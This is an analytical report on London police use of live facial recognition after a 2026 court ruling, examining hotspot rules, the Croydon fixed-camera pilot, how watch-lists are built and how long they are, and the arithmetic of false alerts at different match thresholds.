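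Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety", according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. Issy Clarke of the radio station LBC reported that he also denied having expanded the technology too quickly. The police have reason to be pleased, because the ruling removes the main legal doubt about hotspot deployments, which the force had faced since Bridges, and the judges had read the policy closely.

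Two months later the force announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) described the plan as following both the Croydon pilot and the ruling, although the judges had declined to consider the consequences of permanent cameras. By October the plan included cameras on Oxford Street from December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news.

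The force can reply that the policy applies to a camera on a lamppost just as it does to one on a van, as long as officers switch it on only for authorised deployments. The civil-liberties group Liberty wants the police to stop using the technology until Parliament passes a dedicated law. Its director, Akiko Hart, called the expansion "a major escalation" (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*).

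### Where the appeal stands

Thompson said after the ruling that he would seek to appeal. Big Brother Watch supports him. Its online fund for the litigation and its wider campaign had raised £88,851 from 3,366 supporters by early June 2026, according to Crowdfunder's *STOP mass facial recognition surveillance*. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced whether the Court of Appeal would hear the case, so the April ruling stands.

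Carlo wants the police to reserve live facial recognition for the most serious cases and said the appeal would try to achieve this, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*. That would be difficult on the argument the claimants made in the High Court, because a policy of scanning crowds for shoplifters can be entirely clear. To rule out such a policy, a court would probably have to consider proportionality, and appeal judges are usually reluctant to hear a point that a party chose not to raise earlier.

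The police can also change the text themselves. The Metropolitan Police put the policy under annual review and expected to publish new documents by March 2026. At the end of June, the force's website still gave March as the expected date, and the September 2024 policy remained in force.

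## How far do limits on place and time narrow the scanning?

The Metropolitan Police log lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026, about one a day. The police chose the site because it was a crime hotspot in 280 of them, and were covering an event such as a football match in the other 15. They never relied on specific intelligence that a particular person would be there, so in practice the limit on place is the hotspot rule.

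### A quarter of every district

A hexagon on the force's grid only has to rank in the top quarter of its own police district for crime, so the rule sets no minimum level of crime. The same hexagons would still qualify if crime halved evenly across London, and even the quietest district has hexagons that qualify.

Richmond, for example, is one of London's safer boroughs. The police ran cameras outside its station on 5 March and 16 October and scanned about 15,800 faces over the two days. The software raised five alerts, all correct, and officers arrested nobody.

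Ranking within districts can still be defended. If the force ranked all of London's hexagons together, its vans would presumably spend most of their time in the West End and a few inner boroughs. As it is, the 2026 log lists at least one hotspot deployment in each of the 32 boroughs the force polices.

That spread has not satisfied critics who think the cameras go too often to Black neighbourhoods. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with larger-than-average Black populations, such as Thornton Heath, Northumberland Park and Deptford High Street, according to the London Assembly. Her figures are based on an area's residents, who may differ from the people on its high street, and the police were still using their old policy for most of 2024. Thornton Heath and Deptford High Street each appear once in the 2026 log. But under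 a rule that ranks places by crime, the police will send cameras wherever they record the most crime, regardless of who lives there.

The rule joins its two tests, for crime and for growth in crime, with "and/or", so a hexagon has to pass only one of them. How many hexagons qualify depends on how far the two groups overlap:

- If the quarter with the most crime is also the quarter where crime is growing fastest, 25% of hexagons qualify.
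- If the two groups have no hexagon in common, 50% qualify.
- If crime and growth are unrelated, about 44% qualify, which is 25% plus 25%, less the 6% or so that pass both tests.

The true figure could easily be in the upper half of that range. Growth rates vary more where numbers are small, so a hexagon that goes from two thefts a year to six has tripled its crime. Hexagons with little crime can therefore rank high for growth while those with the most crime do not.

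The police seem to use a stricter method than their policy requires. Lindsey Chiswick, the senior official responsible for live facial recognition at the force, told the High Court that hotspots cover 25% of London, which is what one would expect if analysts score each hexagon, rank the scores once and take the top quarter. But the policy also allows areas to qualify in other ways.

### The streets around a hotspot

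The 300-metre margin, in which police may put cameras on "access routes", can be much larger than the hotspot itself.

A hexagon with sides of 200 metres covers about 0.10 square kilometres. If the police could also use all the ground within 300 metres of its edge, the strips along the six sides would add 0.36 square kilometres, and the rounded corners, which together make a circle with a radius of 300 metres, would add another 0.28. The total would be about 0.75 square kilometres, seven times the area of the hexagon, and the shape would be a kilometre across at its widest.

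This is an upper bound, because only access routes count. Six streets leading out of the hexagon, each 20 metres wide, would add less than 0.04 square kilometres in their first 300 metres. Neighbouring hotspots also share parts of their margins, so across the city the margins increase the area by far less than sevenfold.

However, area understates the margin in one respect. The police would park a van on a street rather than in a garden, so the number of nearby streets they may use matters more. Holgate and Farbey quote no definition of an access route, and in a dense part of London most streets within 300 metres lead to the hotspot directly or indirectly.

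### 85% of London, or 7.6%?

In the 2026 case, both sides tried to estimate how much of London the rule covers. The claimants instructed Martin Utley, a professor at University College London who applies mathematical models to health care. He used public data as of January 2024 and divided the police district into squares rather than hexagons. He estimated that 47% of the district could count as hotspots and that the police could use access points in a further 38%, for a total of 85%.

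Chiswick objected that Utley had counted private homes, gardens and the River Thames, where the police cannot put cameras, and had treated all the ground within 300 metres as an access route. The force's own model counted only public ground inside hotspots where a deployment was physically feasible, which came to 7.6% of London. Chiswick thought even this figure was too high, because the model could not allow for trees, bins and narrow pavements.

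Utley then commissioned a mapping company to measure roads, tracks, paths and roadsides. From those measurements, he estimated that 52% was in hotspots and another 10% on access routes, 62% in all.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Utley, 85% | Hotspots (47%) and the ground within 300 metres of them (38%) | All land and water in the police district |
| Utley, 62% | Roads and paths in hotspots (52%) and on access routes (10%) | Apparently, all roads and paths in the district |
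| Police, 25% | Hotspots | All of London |
| Police, 7.6% | Public ground in hotspots where a deployment is feasible | All of London |

The 7.6% and the 62% are compatible because they measure different things. The police reached 7.6% by counting streets and dividing them by the whole of London, including its gardens, buildings and river, so the figure would be far below 100% even if every street were a hotspot. Utley's 52% must be a share of the roads, since it is higher than his figure for all land.

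The two estimates can be roughly compared by the share of roads they cover. Utley's hotspots cover 47% of the land and 52% of the roads, probably because town centres have more street per hectare than suburbs. If the same ratio holds for the police's hotspots, which cover 25% of the land, they contain about 28% of the roads. These figures are before adding access routes, which the police's estimate doesn't seem to include.

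Most of the remaining gap may come from the "and/or". Utley's 47% is close to the 50% you get by counting every hexagon (he used squares) that passes either test, while the police's 25% is what a single test gives. If that explains the gap, Utley estimated what the policy permits and the police estimated how they apply it, and both could be about right.

The judges did not choose between them. They refused to admit Utley's reports or Chiswick's last reply to him, and compared the exchange to a game of ping pong. They found the size of the area irrelevant to lawfulness. They also pointed out that the share of London that qualifies follows from the force's decision to take the top quarter instead of, say, the top tenth, a decision the claimants had not challenged. They added that Utley had considered only one part of the policy.

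Those are good reasons for a court to set the figures aside, but the figures still matter to anyone asking whether the rule confines the cameras. Even the police's figure leaves them a great deal of choice. Greater London covers about 1,570 square kilometres, so the grid has roughly 15,000 hexagons, of which about 3,800 would be hotspots. In the first nine and a half months of 2026 the police set up at about 85 hotspot sites. The rule allows thousands of sites, so it can't be what keeps the number near 85, and the supply of vans and officers probably does that.

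### Busy places and hotspots

In answer to the claimants' complaint about busy places, Chiswick accepted that crime and crowds often go together, because a crowd contains more potential victims and offenders and makes it easier to get away. The scoring reinforces this link because analysts count the crimes in each hexagon without dividing by the number of people who pass through. A shopping street can therefore score high even if the risk to each shopper is low.

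She denied, though, that the police choose places because they are crowded. Both the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush and Thornton Heath were hotspots, but the cameras had scanned about 97 faces a minute at Westfield and about 9 at Thornton Heath. She also listed busy places that would not meet the criteria, including Tate Modern, Tower Bridge, Bexley town centre and Knightsbridge. The judges called these observations "powerful".

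On 13 April 2026, eight days before the judgment, the police ran cameras for five hours on Brompton Road in Knightsbridge, which is listed in the log as a crime hotspot. The cameras scanned 11,830 faces and produced one alert, which did not lead to an arrest. In March the police had also deployed to a hotspot at "Broadway, Bexley", which may be the town centre that Chiswick meant.

None of this necessarily breaches the policy. Chiswick made her statement in October 2025, and the rankings may have changed since. But the scores cover three years of crime, so a hexagon is unlikely to rise far in six months. It is more likely that the police relied on intelligence, on recent growth in crime, or on an access route to a nearby hotspot. Outsiders can't tell, because the log gives only "Crime Hotspot" as the reason. It doesn't identify the hexagon or the offences that qualified it, or show whether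 the camera stood inside it. People also couldn't have used Chiswick's list to predict where they would not be scanned.

### A few hours at a time

Nine in ten of the 2026 deployments lasted between three and seven hours, and the median was a little over five. The shortest, at an event in Haringey, lasted 1 hour 54 minutes. Only one hotspot deployment, in Brixton in May, lasted more than seven hours, although the police ran some cameras for up to ten hours at the Notting Hill Carnival.

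These lengths are about what a team of officers can manage in one shift, which is probably the reason for them. None of the policy's six conditions sets a maximum number of hours or a minimum gap before the cameras return.

The number of deployments can grow even if each one stays short. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission counted 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, or slightly more than one every two days. In 2026 the rate was almost double that.

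The vans also go back to the same places. More than a dozen sites had five visits each between January and mid-October. The vans went to Wood Green on 20 January, 18 March, 22 May, 24 July and 16 September, about two months apart. Lewisham High Street had six visits.

North End, the main shopping street in Croydon, had 25 deployments by the end of August and 30 by 16 October. Those 30 averaged 3 hours 44 minutes and totalled about 112 hours. The cameras scanned about 621,000 faces, around 13% of all the faces in the log, and officers made 238 arrests. The police can return there so often because they no longer need a van.

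### The Croydon pilot

The pilot of fixed cameras at either end of the high street ran from October 2025 to March 2026, with specialists monitoring the pictures remotely. Someone who walked the length of the street during a deployment would presumably have passed both sets of cameras and been counted twice.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras in 24 operations and officers made 173 arrests, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. There was one false alert, after which officers spoke briefly to the person and let them go. The public log is consistent with this, listing 12 deployments at North End from January to March, with 89 arrests, about 262,000 faces and one false alert, on 9 January.

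At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras would have run for about 100 hours in all, a little over 2% of the six months. The police made one arrest for about every 2,700 faces scanned in Croydon, compared with one for every 20,500 at Oxford Circus on 12 February. Anyone who accepts the scanning of bystanders in order to find wanted people should prefer Croydon to Oxford Circus, at least on these figures.

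The police also reported that 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place in Croydon, and cited this as evidence that the pilot helped to keep hotspots safe. The figure partly eases the doubt about whether people on a watch-list have any connection with the place, since most of those arrested evidently did. But nearly two in five offences had happened outside Croydon, and Croydon is a whole borough, while a hotspot is about 400 metres across. The share of offences committed in or near the high street must therefore be lower than 61%.

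Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same six months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%. In the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*, Croydon's mayor, Jason Perry, had already credited the pilot with making the streets safer. It may have done so, since taking 173 wanted people off the streets could well reduce crime, and others may have stayed away.

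However, the comparison can't establish this. The force published no figures for similar town centres without fixed cameras, so crime may have fallen there as well. The force also chose Croydon partly because it was a hotspot, and when crime in a place is unusually high, it tends to fall back towards its average whatever the police do.

A proper evaluation could settle some of these points. In January the force promised one "in the coming months", according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). By early December it appeared to have published only its own summary of results, although it had announced in June that it would extend the scheme.

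### Do many short operations make a standing one?

The cameras on North End in Croydon ran for less than 2% of the hours between 1 January and 16 October. At that pace, they would scan fewer than 800,000 faces a year. If the police ran them for 12 hours a day at the same rate of about 5,500 faces an hour, they would scan some 24 million. That figure could be much too high if the police pick the busiest hours, but switching the cameras off still does more to limit scanning in Croydon than any rule about place.

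The fixed cameras have not led to a steady increase either. The police used them about once a week during the pilot and about once every 11 days afterwards, with a gap of nearly five weeks between 25 June and 29 July.

The scanning may feel different to people who use the street every day, because they can be scanned repeatedly. Of the 30 deployments, 29 were on weekdays. A shop assistant who passed the cameras during each of those would have been scanned 29 times in less than ten months. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal did not decide whether the slight effect of one scan grows when the cameras scan the same person week after week.

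The reason for each deployment also hardly changes. On the European Commission's reading of Article 5, a search for one man at a festival ends when the festival does, but a crime hotspot has no such end date. North End's crime figures for the past three years barely change from one week to the next, so whatever justified the last deployment will nearly always justify another. The force's reasons for choosing Croydon included the "success of previous deployments", so it will presumably keep returning to sites where the cameras find many people.

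An authorising officer could break this cycle by deciding that another visit would be disproportionate. But the passages of the policy that Holgate and Farbey quote contain no instruction to officers to consider how often the cameras have been there before.

North End therefore falls between the two, with brief operations that the police can repeat indefinitely for the same reason. The scanning is limited in time, but only because the police decide to stop, since no rule makes them. The hours depend largely on how many officers are free. Fixed cameras ease this constraint somewhat by releasing the vans for use elsewhere, and the force counts this among the cameras' advantages.

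### From Croydon to the West End

When the Metropolitan Police announced the fixed cameras for the West End and Soho in June, they said they would also work with councils to speed up the rollout elsewhere from 2027. The plan includes six more areas in the coming year, according to Big Brother Watch's summary of a *Guardian* report (2026). In August the group reported, summarising a second *Guardian* report (2026), that Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, wanted permanent cameras on Oxford Street as part of his plan to close it to traffic.

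Whether the cameras are permanent is partly a matter of words. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* calls them "permanent", while Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* calls them "semi-permanent". The police prefer "static", and say they will move the cameras to "target emerging hotspots" as crime shifts. This fits the hotspot rule. If the cameras drive thieves from one street to the next, the next street rises in the ranking and the cameras can follow, which the police would see as the rule working properly. But success in one place does not reduce the area open to scanning, since a quarter of each district qualifies however much crime there is.

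How many hours the cameras run matters more to passers-by than whether their lamppost mounts are permanent. The June announcement gives neither the hours nor the number of cameras. Foot reported that there would be dozens, scanning hundreds of thousands of faces a day. The police have scanned an average of about 16,000 a day across all of London in 2026, so this would be more than a tenfold increase. To reach it, they would have to run several busy sites for much of every day, which they have not done in Croydon.

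Oxford Street is already one of the most scanned streets in the city. By mid-October the police had held 12 deployments along it, from Marble Arch to Oxford Circus, and five more at Tottenham Court Road, near its eastern end. The deployments took place on 17 days and lasted about 90 hours in total, and the cameras processed about 522,000 faces. If the police use the fixed cameras as they used Croydon's, the number of days might not even double. If they instead ran one site for five hours every day and scanned the same number of faces per hour, the cameras would scan more than 10 million faces a year.

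Supporters of the plan include Westminster City Council and the New West End Company, which represents local businesses and calls live facial recognition an effective tool against crime. The company is exploring funding for the scheme with the police. The policy's criteria for choosing a place do not include money, but if businesses or councils pay for cameras, areas that can afford them may get them sooner than areas that have as much crime but cannot.

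Liberty (2026) called the prospect of permanent cameras on Oxford Street "a significant expansion of surveillance in public spaces" and asked for full transparency about their use. In November, a month before the Oxford Street cameras were due to start, the policing minister and Croydon MP Sarah Jones promised legislation to set "parameters and principles" for police use of live facial recognition, according to Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

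## Who is put on a watch-list, and what keeps it short?

When the Metropolitan Police announced in January 2020 that they were about to put live facial recognition into operation, they promised a "bespoke" watch-list of up to 2,500 suspects for each deployment. Most would be suspected of serious violence, gun and knife crime or child sexual exploitation, according to Tony Thompson's *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition* (2020). By August 2026 the lists had more than 18,000 entries. None of the rules that Holgate and Farbey quote from the current policy sets a maximum, so the length depends on how many people fit the policy's categories.

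### Who qualifies

The police may put five categories of people on the list for a crime hotspot. The last column shows whether the same people may also be on the list for an event, such as a football match.

| Category | Required link with the hotspot | Also on event lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects sought by the local command | The command responsible for the site must be looking for them, for a type of offence approved for that hotspot | Only if the offence threatens public safety |
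| People under court orders who can be arrested for a breach | The order must relate to an approved type of offence, but the person need not have any tie to the area | Mainly if the order concerns violence, weapons, terrorism or sexual offences |
| Suspects in serious crimes | None | Yes |
| People wanted by the courts | None | Yes |
| Offenders under public-protection arrangements | None | Yes |

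Under public-protection arrangements, police, probation and prison services jointly manage sexual and violent offenders in the community. "Wanted by the courts" has no minimum level of seriousness, so it covers a man who missed a hearing about a stolen bicycle as well as one who fled a murder trial.

A watch-list can include people who are not wanted by the police, such as those keeping to the terms of a court order and offenders who attend every probation appointment. The government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* is therefore wrong to call it a "specific list of people wanted by the police".

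The approved offence types tie a watch-list only loosely to a place. Of the 11 types, theft, violence and drugs probably account for much of the crime on any high street. Officers are supposed to approve only the "main" types at a hotspot, but the passages quoted in the judgment set no limit on how many they can approve. One of the 11 types is bail offences, such as failing to turn up at court, which have little to do with any particular street.

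The rule would produce noticeably different lists only if officers approved a narrow type, such as firearms offences, and nothing else.

### Missing people, victims and witnesses

The police routinely add missing people to a watch-list only at a "missing person hotspot", and no deployment in the 2026 log was at one. Elsewhere, they need specific intelligence that a missing person, a vulnerable person or a victim of serious crime is likely to be in the area. Listing a victim must also be necessary for an investigation or for the victim's safety.

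The police therefore need a reason to expect a missing teenager at a particular place, but they don't need one for a man who skipped a court date. One argument for this difference is that some missing people do not want to be found, such as an adult who has left a violent home, and victims may have chosen not to go to the police.

National guidance goes further than the London policy. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) also lets forces list witnesses and close associates of wanted people, by exception and with written reasons. In one of its examples, the only CCTV footage of a gang knife attack doesn't show the attackers' faces but does show several bystanders who must have seen them. Police could put those bystanders on a list to find and question them. The College suggests dividing the list into sections, so that officers who get an alert know whether they are about to speak to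 a witness or a suspect.

The College also wants forces to record whether a list includes anyone believed to be under 18 or under 13. Children up to the age of 13 are harder for software to recognise and tell apart, so a young child's picture on a list may produce more false alerts on other children.

### From 2,500 entries to 18,749

Arturo Lonighi, the Equality and Human Rights Commission's statistician, also measured the watch-lists used in the 130 London deployments he counted between September 2024 and May 2025. According to Holgate and Farbey, the shortest had 13,419 entries, the longest 19,199 and the average 15,537. In the first days of January 2026 the lists had about 16,800. They reached 18,749 at the Notting Hill Carnival on 30 August and still had about 18,500 in mid-October, according to the Metropolitan Police log. The lists have not grown steadily, since none in 2026 has been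 as long as the longest Lonighi found.

The College says a list should not be "excessive for the purpose of the LFR deployment". It wants police to review the list before each deployment to make sure every image is necessary and proportionate, and to load the list no more than 24 hours before the deployment starts.

Officers probably don't check each image, since 17,000 images at ten seconds each would take one person 47 hours. Presumably the force's computers select people from its records by category, and officers check only the categories.

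The word "excessive" does little to keep a watch-list short either, because what counts as excessive depends on the purpose. A hotspot deployment in London aims to find the people on the watch-list, and no list is too long for that purpose. The authorising officer's duty to consider proportionality is a better check, but it mainly concerns how many passers-by the cameras affect, which doesn't depend on the length of the list.

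Outsiders can't check how many people on the list fall into each category. In 2024 someone asked the Metropolitan Police for a breakdown, and the force refused. According to its *Freedom of information request reference no: 01.FOI.24.036325*, the figures would tell wanted people what officers were looking for and could help them avoid detection. That is a poor reason to withhold totals, though it would be a good one for withholding names. The categories are already public in the policy, and knowing that 9,000 other people also have warrants out for them wouldn't help a wanted person.

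### Do the police use the same list twice?

In the 2026 case, Squires relied on pairs of lists from 2023 and 2024 that were the same length. The judges did not decide whether lists had been reused, partly because the claimants had not pleaded or prepared their case in a way that allowed a reliable conclusion.

The 2026 log has more of these pairs. On 31 March the lists at Dagenham Heathway and Seven Sisters Road both had 17,895 entries. On 4 September the lists at Clapham Junction and Walworth Road both had 18,519, and on 22 September those at Tooting and Hammersmith both had 18,461.

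These matches are weaker evidence than they look. On about 110 days the police ran hotspot deployments in two or more places, and the lists usually differed in length by only about ten entries. With gaps that small, some lists will be the same length by chance. Two lists were the same length on four of those days and differed by one entry on eight. Chance would produce about twice as many one-entry gaps as ties, because either list can be the longer one.

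A fourth tie, on 3 June, may be a clerical error. The log lists 17,348 entries for both Forest Gate and Marble Arch that day, about 400 fewer than on the days before and after. The same number appears for Edmonton on 4 March and Leyton on 14 April. The police delete each list within 24 hours, so they can't have kept one from March until June. Someone may have copied an old row and forgotten to change the figure.

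The date is a much better guide to the length of a watch-list than the place is. Day after day, lists for different parts of London are almost the same length, and they rise and fall together. On 29 April the lists for Bethnal Green and Oxford Circus had 17,931 and 17,927 entries. Two days later, those for Dagenham and Shepherd's Bush had 17,527 and 17,509.

Watch-lists for events were also about as long as those used elsewhere a day or two earlier. For two football deployments in Haringey on 22 February, the police used a list of 17,232 entries, compared with 17,265 at a hotspot in Bethnal Green two days before. At King's Cross on 16 May, apparently the protest deployment that Statewatch describes as the first of its kind, the list had 17,314 entries, compared with 17,550 in Croydon the previous day. The Carnival list was only about 200 entries longer than the one for Croydon two days earlier.

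The simplest explanation is that the police draw up one London-wide core list each day and add or remove a small number of people for each site. The three categories that need no link with a hotspot are also the three that police may put on any event list, so they probably make up most of that core. The lengths of the lists can't prove this, because two lists of 17,000 could in theory have no names in common. Only the lists themselves, or the breakdown that the force refused to publish, would show whether it is true.

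Copying a whole watch-list from one area to another would matter legally, because the policy doesn't allow the police to look for one local command's shoplifters in another command's streets. Using the same core of names twice is within the rules, and deleting the list doesn't prevent it, because the police can rebuild the list from the same records the next morning. Deletion keeps the list up to date but doesn't keep it short.

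### Greater Manchester

For a few days in December 2025, Greater Manchester Police seemed to be tailoring their watch-lists to each location. Their *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* records a list of 9,233 entries in Manchester city centre on 12 December and one of 2,734 the next day at Pendleton, a shopping precinct in Salford.

The Pendleton list was one of the last short ones. Every list from October to early December had roughly 3,000 entries, including those for the city centre. From 29 December no list had fewer than 8,684, even in the small town of Leigh, where the cameras detected fewer than 2,000 faces on each of three days in the spring.

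Location doesn't explain the remaining differences either. In Wigan town centre the list had 12,990 entries on 4 March and 9,641 ten days later. It had 9,063 at a music awards ceremony in Manchester on the night of 26 March and 13,809 in Bolton the next day. The force seems to switch between a few standard lists, and the register doesn't include the reasons for its choices. By the summer of 2026 the list usually had about 9,800 entries, which is long for an area with roughly a third of London's population.

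### Nine people out of 15,537

Lonighi also calculated the share of people on each watch-list whom the London police identified. The average was 0.06% per deployment, or about nine people on a list of average length (15,537). The highest was 0.16%, or about 25 people on a list of that length, and the lowest was zero.

The police can argue that they need a long list because each entry is so unlikely to lead to a match. If the chance is 0.06% per deployment, a list of 2,500, the limit they announced in 2020, would produce one or two matches per deployment, while a list of 100 would produce one about every 17 deployments. The police would scan the same number of passers-by with either list, but the longer one would make false alerts more likely.

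The arrest figures support the police here. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports that the force's live cameras led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them connected with violence against women and girls. Of the people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. If the police had been allowed to list only people with some link to the place, they might have lost more than half of those arrests.

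Critics can instead read the yield of 0.06% as a sign that the police didn't expect any particular person to be there. A rough comparison supports this reading. The average deployment in Lonighi's sample scanned about 13,100 faces, or 0.15% of London's population of about nine million. If the police had filled the watch-list with 15,537 Londoners picked at random, and the software had recognised 89% of those who walked past, as it did in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, they would have found about 20 of them, compared with the nine they did find.

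That doesn't show that hotspots are bad places to look, because the cameras count some people more than once, many wanted people will have left London, and others will turn round when they see the signs. But the figures provide no evidence that people on the list are more common at the chosen sites than elsewhere.

A long list also makes it easier to justify the choice of place. With nine matches on average, the police can be almost certain of meeting the College's condition that someone on the list is likely to be there, even if they cannot say who. With a list of 100, they would struggle to meet that condition at most sites.

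Manchester's police force lengthened its watch-list while it kept returning to the city centre, which allows a crude test of what adding names achieves.

| Manchester city centre | Short lists (2,823 to 3,108 entries) | Long lists (8,684 to 13,830 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 6 | 27 |
| Faces seen | 128,648 | 428,970 |
| Alerts | 30 | 268 |
| Faces per alert | about 4,300 | about 1,600 |
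| Arrests | 14 | 68 |
| Faces per arrest | about 9,200 | about 6,300 |

The lists became at least three times as long and alerts per face rose by a factor of 2.7, but arrests per face rose by only about 45%. Most of the new alerts were recorded under "Outcome Other", which accounted for 7 of the 30 alerts with short lists and 144 of the 268 with long ones.

Greater Manchester Police do not explain that column. It probably includes many checks on people under court orders, which may be worthwhile police work. With only 14 arrests in the first group, part of the difference could also be chance. Still, the force seems to have added mostly people it wanted to check on rather than arrest.

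### Where the pictures come from

Most of the images are custody photographs. British Transport Police, who police the railways, use their own custody photographs or, if they have none, one from the Police National Database. A senior commander must authorise any other picture, and only in exceptional circumstances, according to British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The College lets forces use images from public bodies, private companies, individuals and foreign police if the authorising officer agrees. For a missing teenager whom the police have never arrested, a family snapshot may be the only picture there is. (Shops that scan for suspected thieves keep lists of their own, outside these rules.)

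Police take these photographs after an arrest, so their collections include many people who were never charged. In 2012 the High Court ruled that it was unlawful to keep photographs of people who were not charged or were acquitted. The government's biometrics commissioner has since reported that forces "continue to retain and use" images of people who were never charged or summonsed, according to Biometric Update's *London police tout success of FRT*.

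After a 2017 review, the Home Office told police forces that people without a conviction could ask to have their photographs deleted, and that forces should normally agree. This puts the burden of asking on the person in the picture, who may not know that the police still have it.

An old photograph doesn't by itself put anyone on a live watch-list. A woman whom police arrested and released in 2015 would have to fit one of the categories today, for instance as a suspect in a serious crime. If she does, the police can use the picture they kept. Old photographs matter more in retrospective searches, which may draw on the whole collection.

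### How people find out, and how they get off the list

None of the rules quoted in the judgment requires the police to tell people they are listed. The reason is obvious for a fugitive, but less so for someone who is obeying a court order and already sees a probation officer every fortnight. Most people on a list probably find out when an officer stops them in the street.

Anyone who wants to know sooner can write to the force's data office, whose address is on the Metropolitan Police website. Data-protection law gives people a right to see what the police hold about them, but the police can withhold it if disclosure would harm an investigation. The force also has a month to reply and, according to a Metropolitan Police leaflet, it deletes the watch-list after every deployment, so the list the person asked about will no longer exist by the time the force replies.

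Police records determine who is on the next watch-list, so a person has to change the record to get off it. Someone under an order can wait for it to expire or ask a court to lift it. A man who missed a court date can go to court and have the warrant withdrawn. If the police computer still shows the warrant afterwards, he can ask the force to correct the entry. Until it does, he could be on the list again every morning.

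## Does a longer watch-list put bystanders at greater risk?

A longer watch-list makes false alerts more likely, and a little probability theory shows by how much.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the software compares a stranger's face with one picture and wrongly finds a match with probability p. It gets that comparison right with probability 1 − p. If the list has N pictures, and a mistake on one makes a mistake on another no more likely, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)^N. A bystander's chance of triggering a false alert is therefore:

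1 − (1 − p)^N

When the result is small, it is almost exactly N × p, so doubling the list doubles the risk.

Because p is tiny, measuring it takes an enormous number of comparisons. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the National Physical Laboratory sent about 400 people, mainly hired extras and some police cadets, past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, about ten times each. It then ran the recorded video against 178,000 custody photographs, roughly ten times as many pictures as on a London watch-list today. At a threshold of 0.60, 12 of the 4,000 walks produced a false alert. That is 12 false alerts in 712 million comparisons, or about one per 59 million.

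With that value of p, the formula gives a risk of 0.0017% for a list of 1,000 names and 0.017% for one of 10,000, or about 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 6,000. The laboratory published the same rates, rounding the smaller one to 0.002%, but Mansfield calculated both by scaling down the result for the long list in the same way, so the match does not confirm the formula. Testing it would require running the video against lists of several lengths and counting the false alerts for each.

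At Oxford Circus on 12 February 2026, police scanned 41,000 faces against a watch-list of 17,282 entries. At a threshold of 0.60, each passer-by would have had about a 1 in 3,400 chance of a false alert, which makes about 12 false alerts in total. The police had set the threshold at 0.64, and they recorded none.

The forecast of twelve is probably too high even for a threshold of 0.60. According to Holgate and Farbey, the Metropolitan Police had one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and 10 September 2024, when the threshold was 0.60 for most of the time. The force's watch-lists had roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, for which the laboratory's figures predict one false alert for every 3,500 to 6,000 faces. The laboratory's rate depends on a handful of people. Its walkers and photographs also included larger shares of Black and Asian people than most crowds do, which may have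 raised the rate.

### Faces that are easy to confuse

The formula treats every comparison as independent, but the 12 false alerts at 0.60 came from only seven people. When the laboratory searched still photographs of its volunteers, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five strangers. Mansfield could not find a reason, but notes that a few people are commonly more prone to false matches than others.

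For someone like that, shortening the list helps less than the formula predicts. Suppose a woman resembles five of the 178,000 people on a list, and the police cut the list at random to a tenth of its length. Under the formula, her risk falls to a tenth, but the chance that at least one of her five lookalikes is still on the list is 41%. The laboratory's rates for short lists may therefore be a little low.

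The assumption fails more obviously for relatives. Two identical twins among the volunteers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, as high as two pictures of the same person usually do. If one identical twin were wanted, the other would probably set off an alert at most deployments he walked past, even at a threshold of 0.64. Two fraternal twins scored no higher against each other than strangers do. A longer list puts a relative at greater risk only because it is more likely to include their brother or sister.

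So hardly anyone's risk matches the average. Most people will probably never trigger a false alert, however often they pass the cameras. A few could trigger one repeatedly, because they look like someone who goes back on the list each morning, when the police rebuild it from the same records.

### The price of a stricter threshold

The table gives the laboratory's results at five thresholds. They come from a run with stricter rules about which faces were clear enough to compare, so there are 10 false alerts at 0.60 instead of 12. The test happened to involve almost exactly as many comparisons as the Oxford Circus deployment, so the last column is also a forecast for that day.

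| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts in 4,000 walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | about 46 |
| 0.58 | 88% | about 19 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 |

The Metropolitan Police used a match threshold of 0.60 from January 2020 to June 2024, then 0.62 for two weeks in July, and have used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. On the laboratory's figures, the software now misses 21 of every 100 listed people who walk past, up from 15. At Oxford Circus, it found nine listed people and probably missed two or three more.

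It may have missed more than that, because people in crowds block the cameras' view of each other. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 91% of the volunteers when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the cameras, and 85% when there were more. Oxford Circus averaged about 143 faces a minute. On the busiest day of the test, recognition fell to 77% for people shorter than 170 centimetres, probably because taller people blocked the view.

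Ordinary deployments don't show how many people the software misses. Before September 2024, London's cameras produced about one alert for every 700 faces, and in the following year about one for every 1,500. If the laboratory's figures are right, the stricter threshold accounts for only a small part of that drop. The new watch-list policy and a different choice of streets could explain the rest, but the alert counts can't show whether they do.

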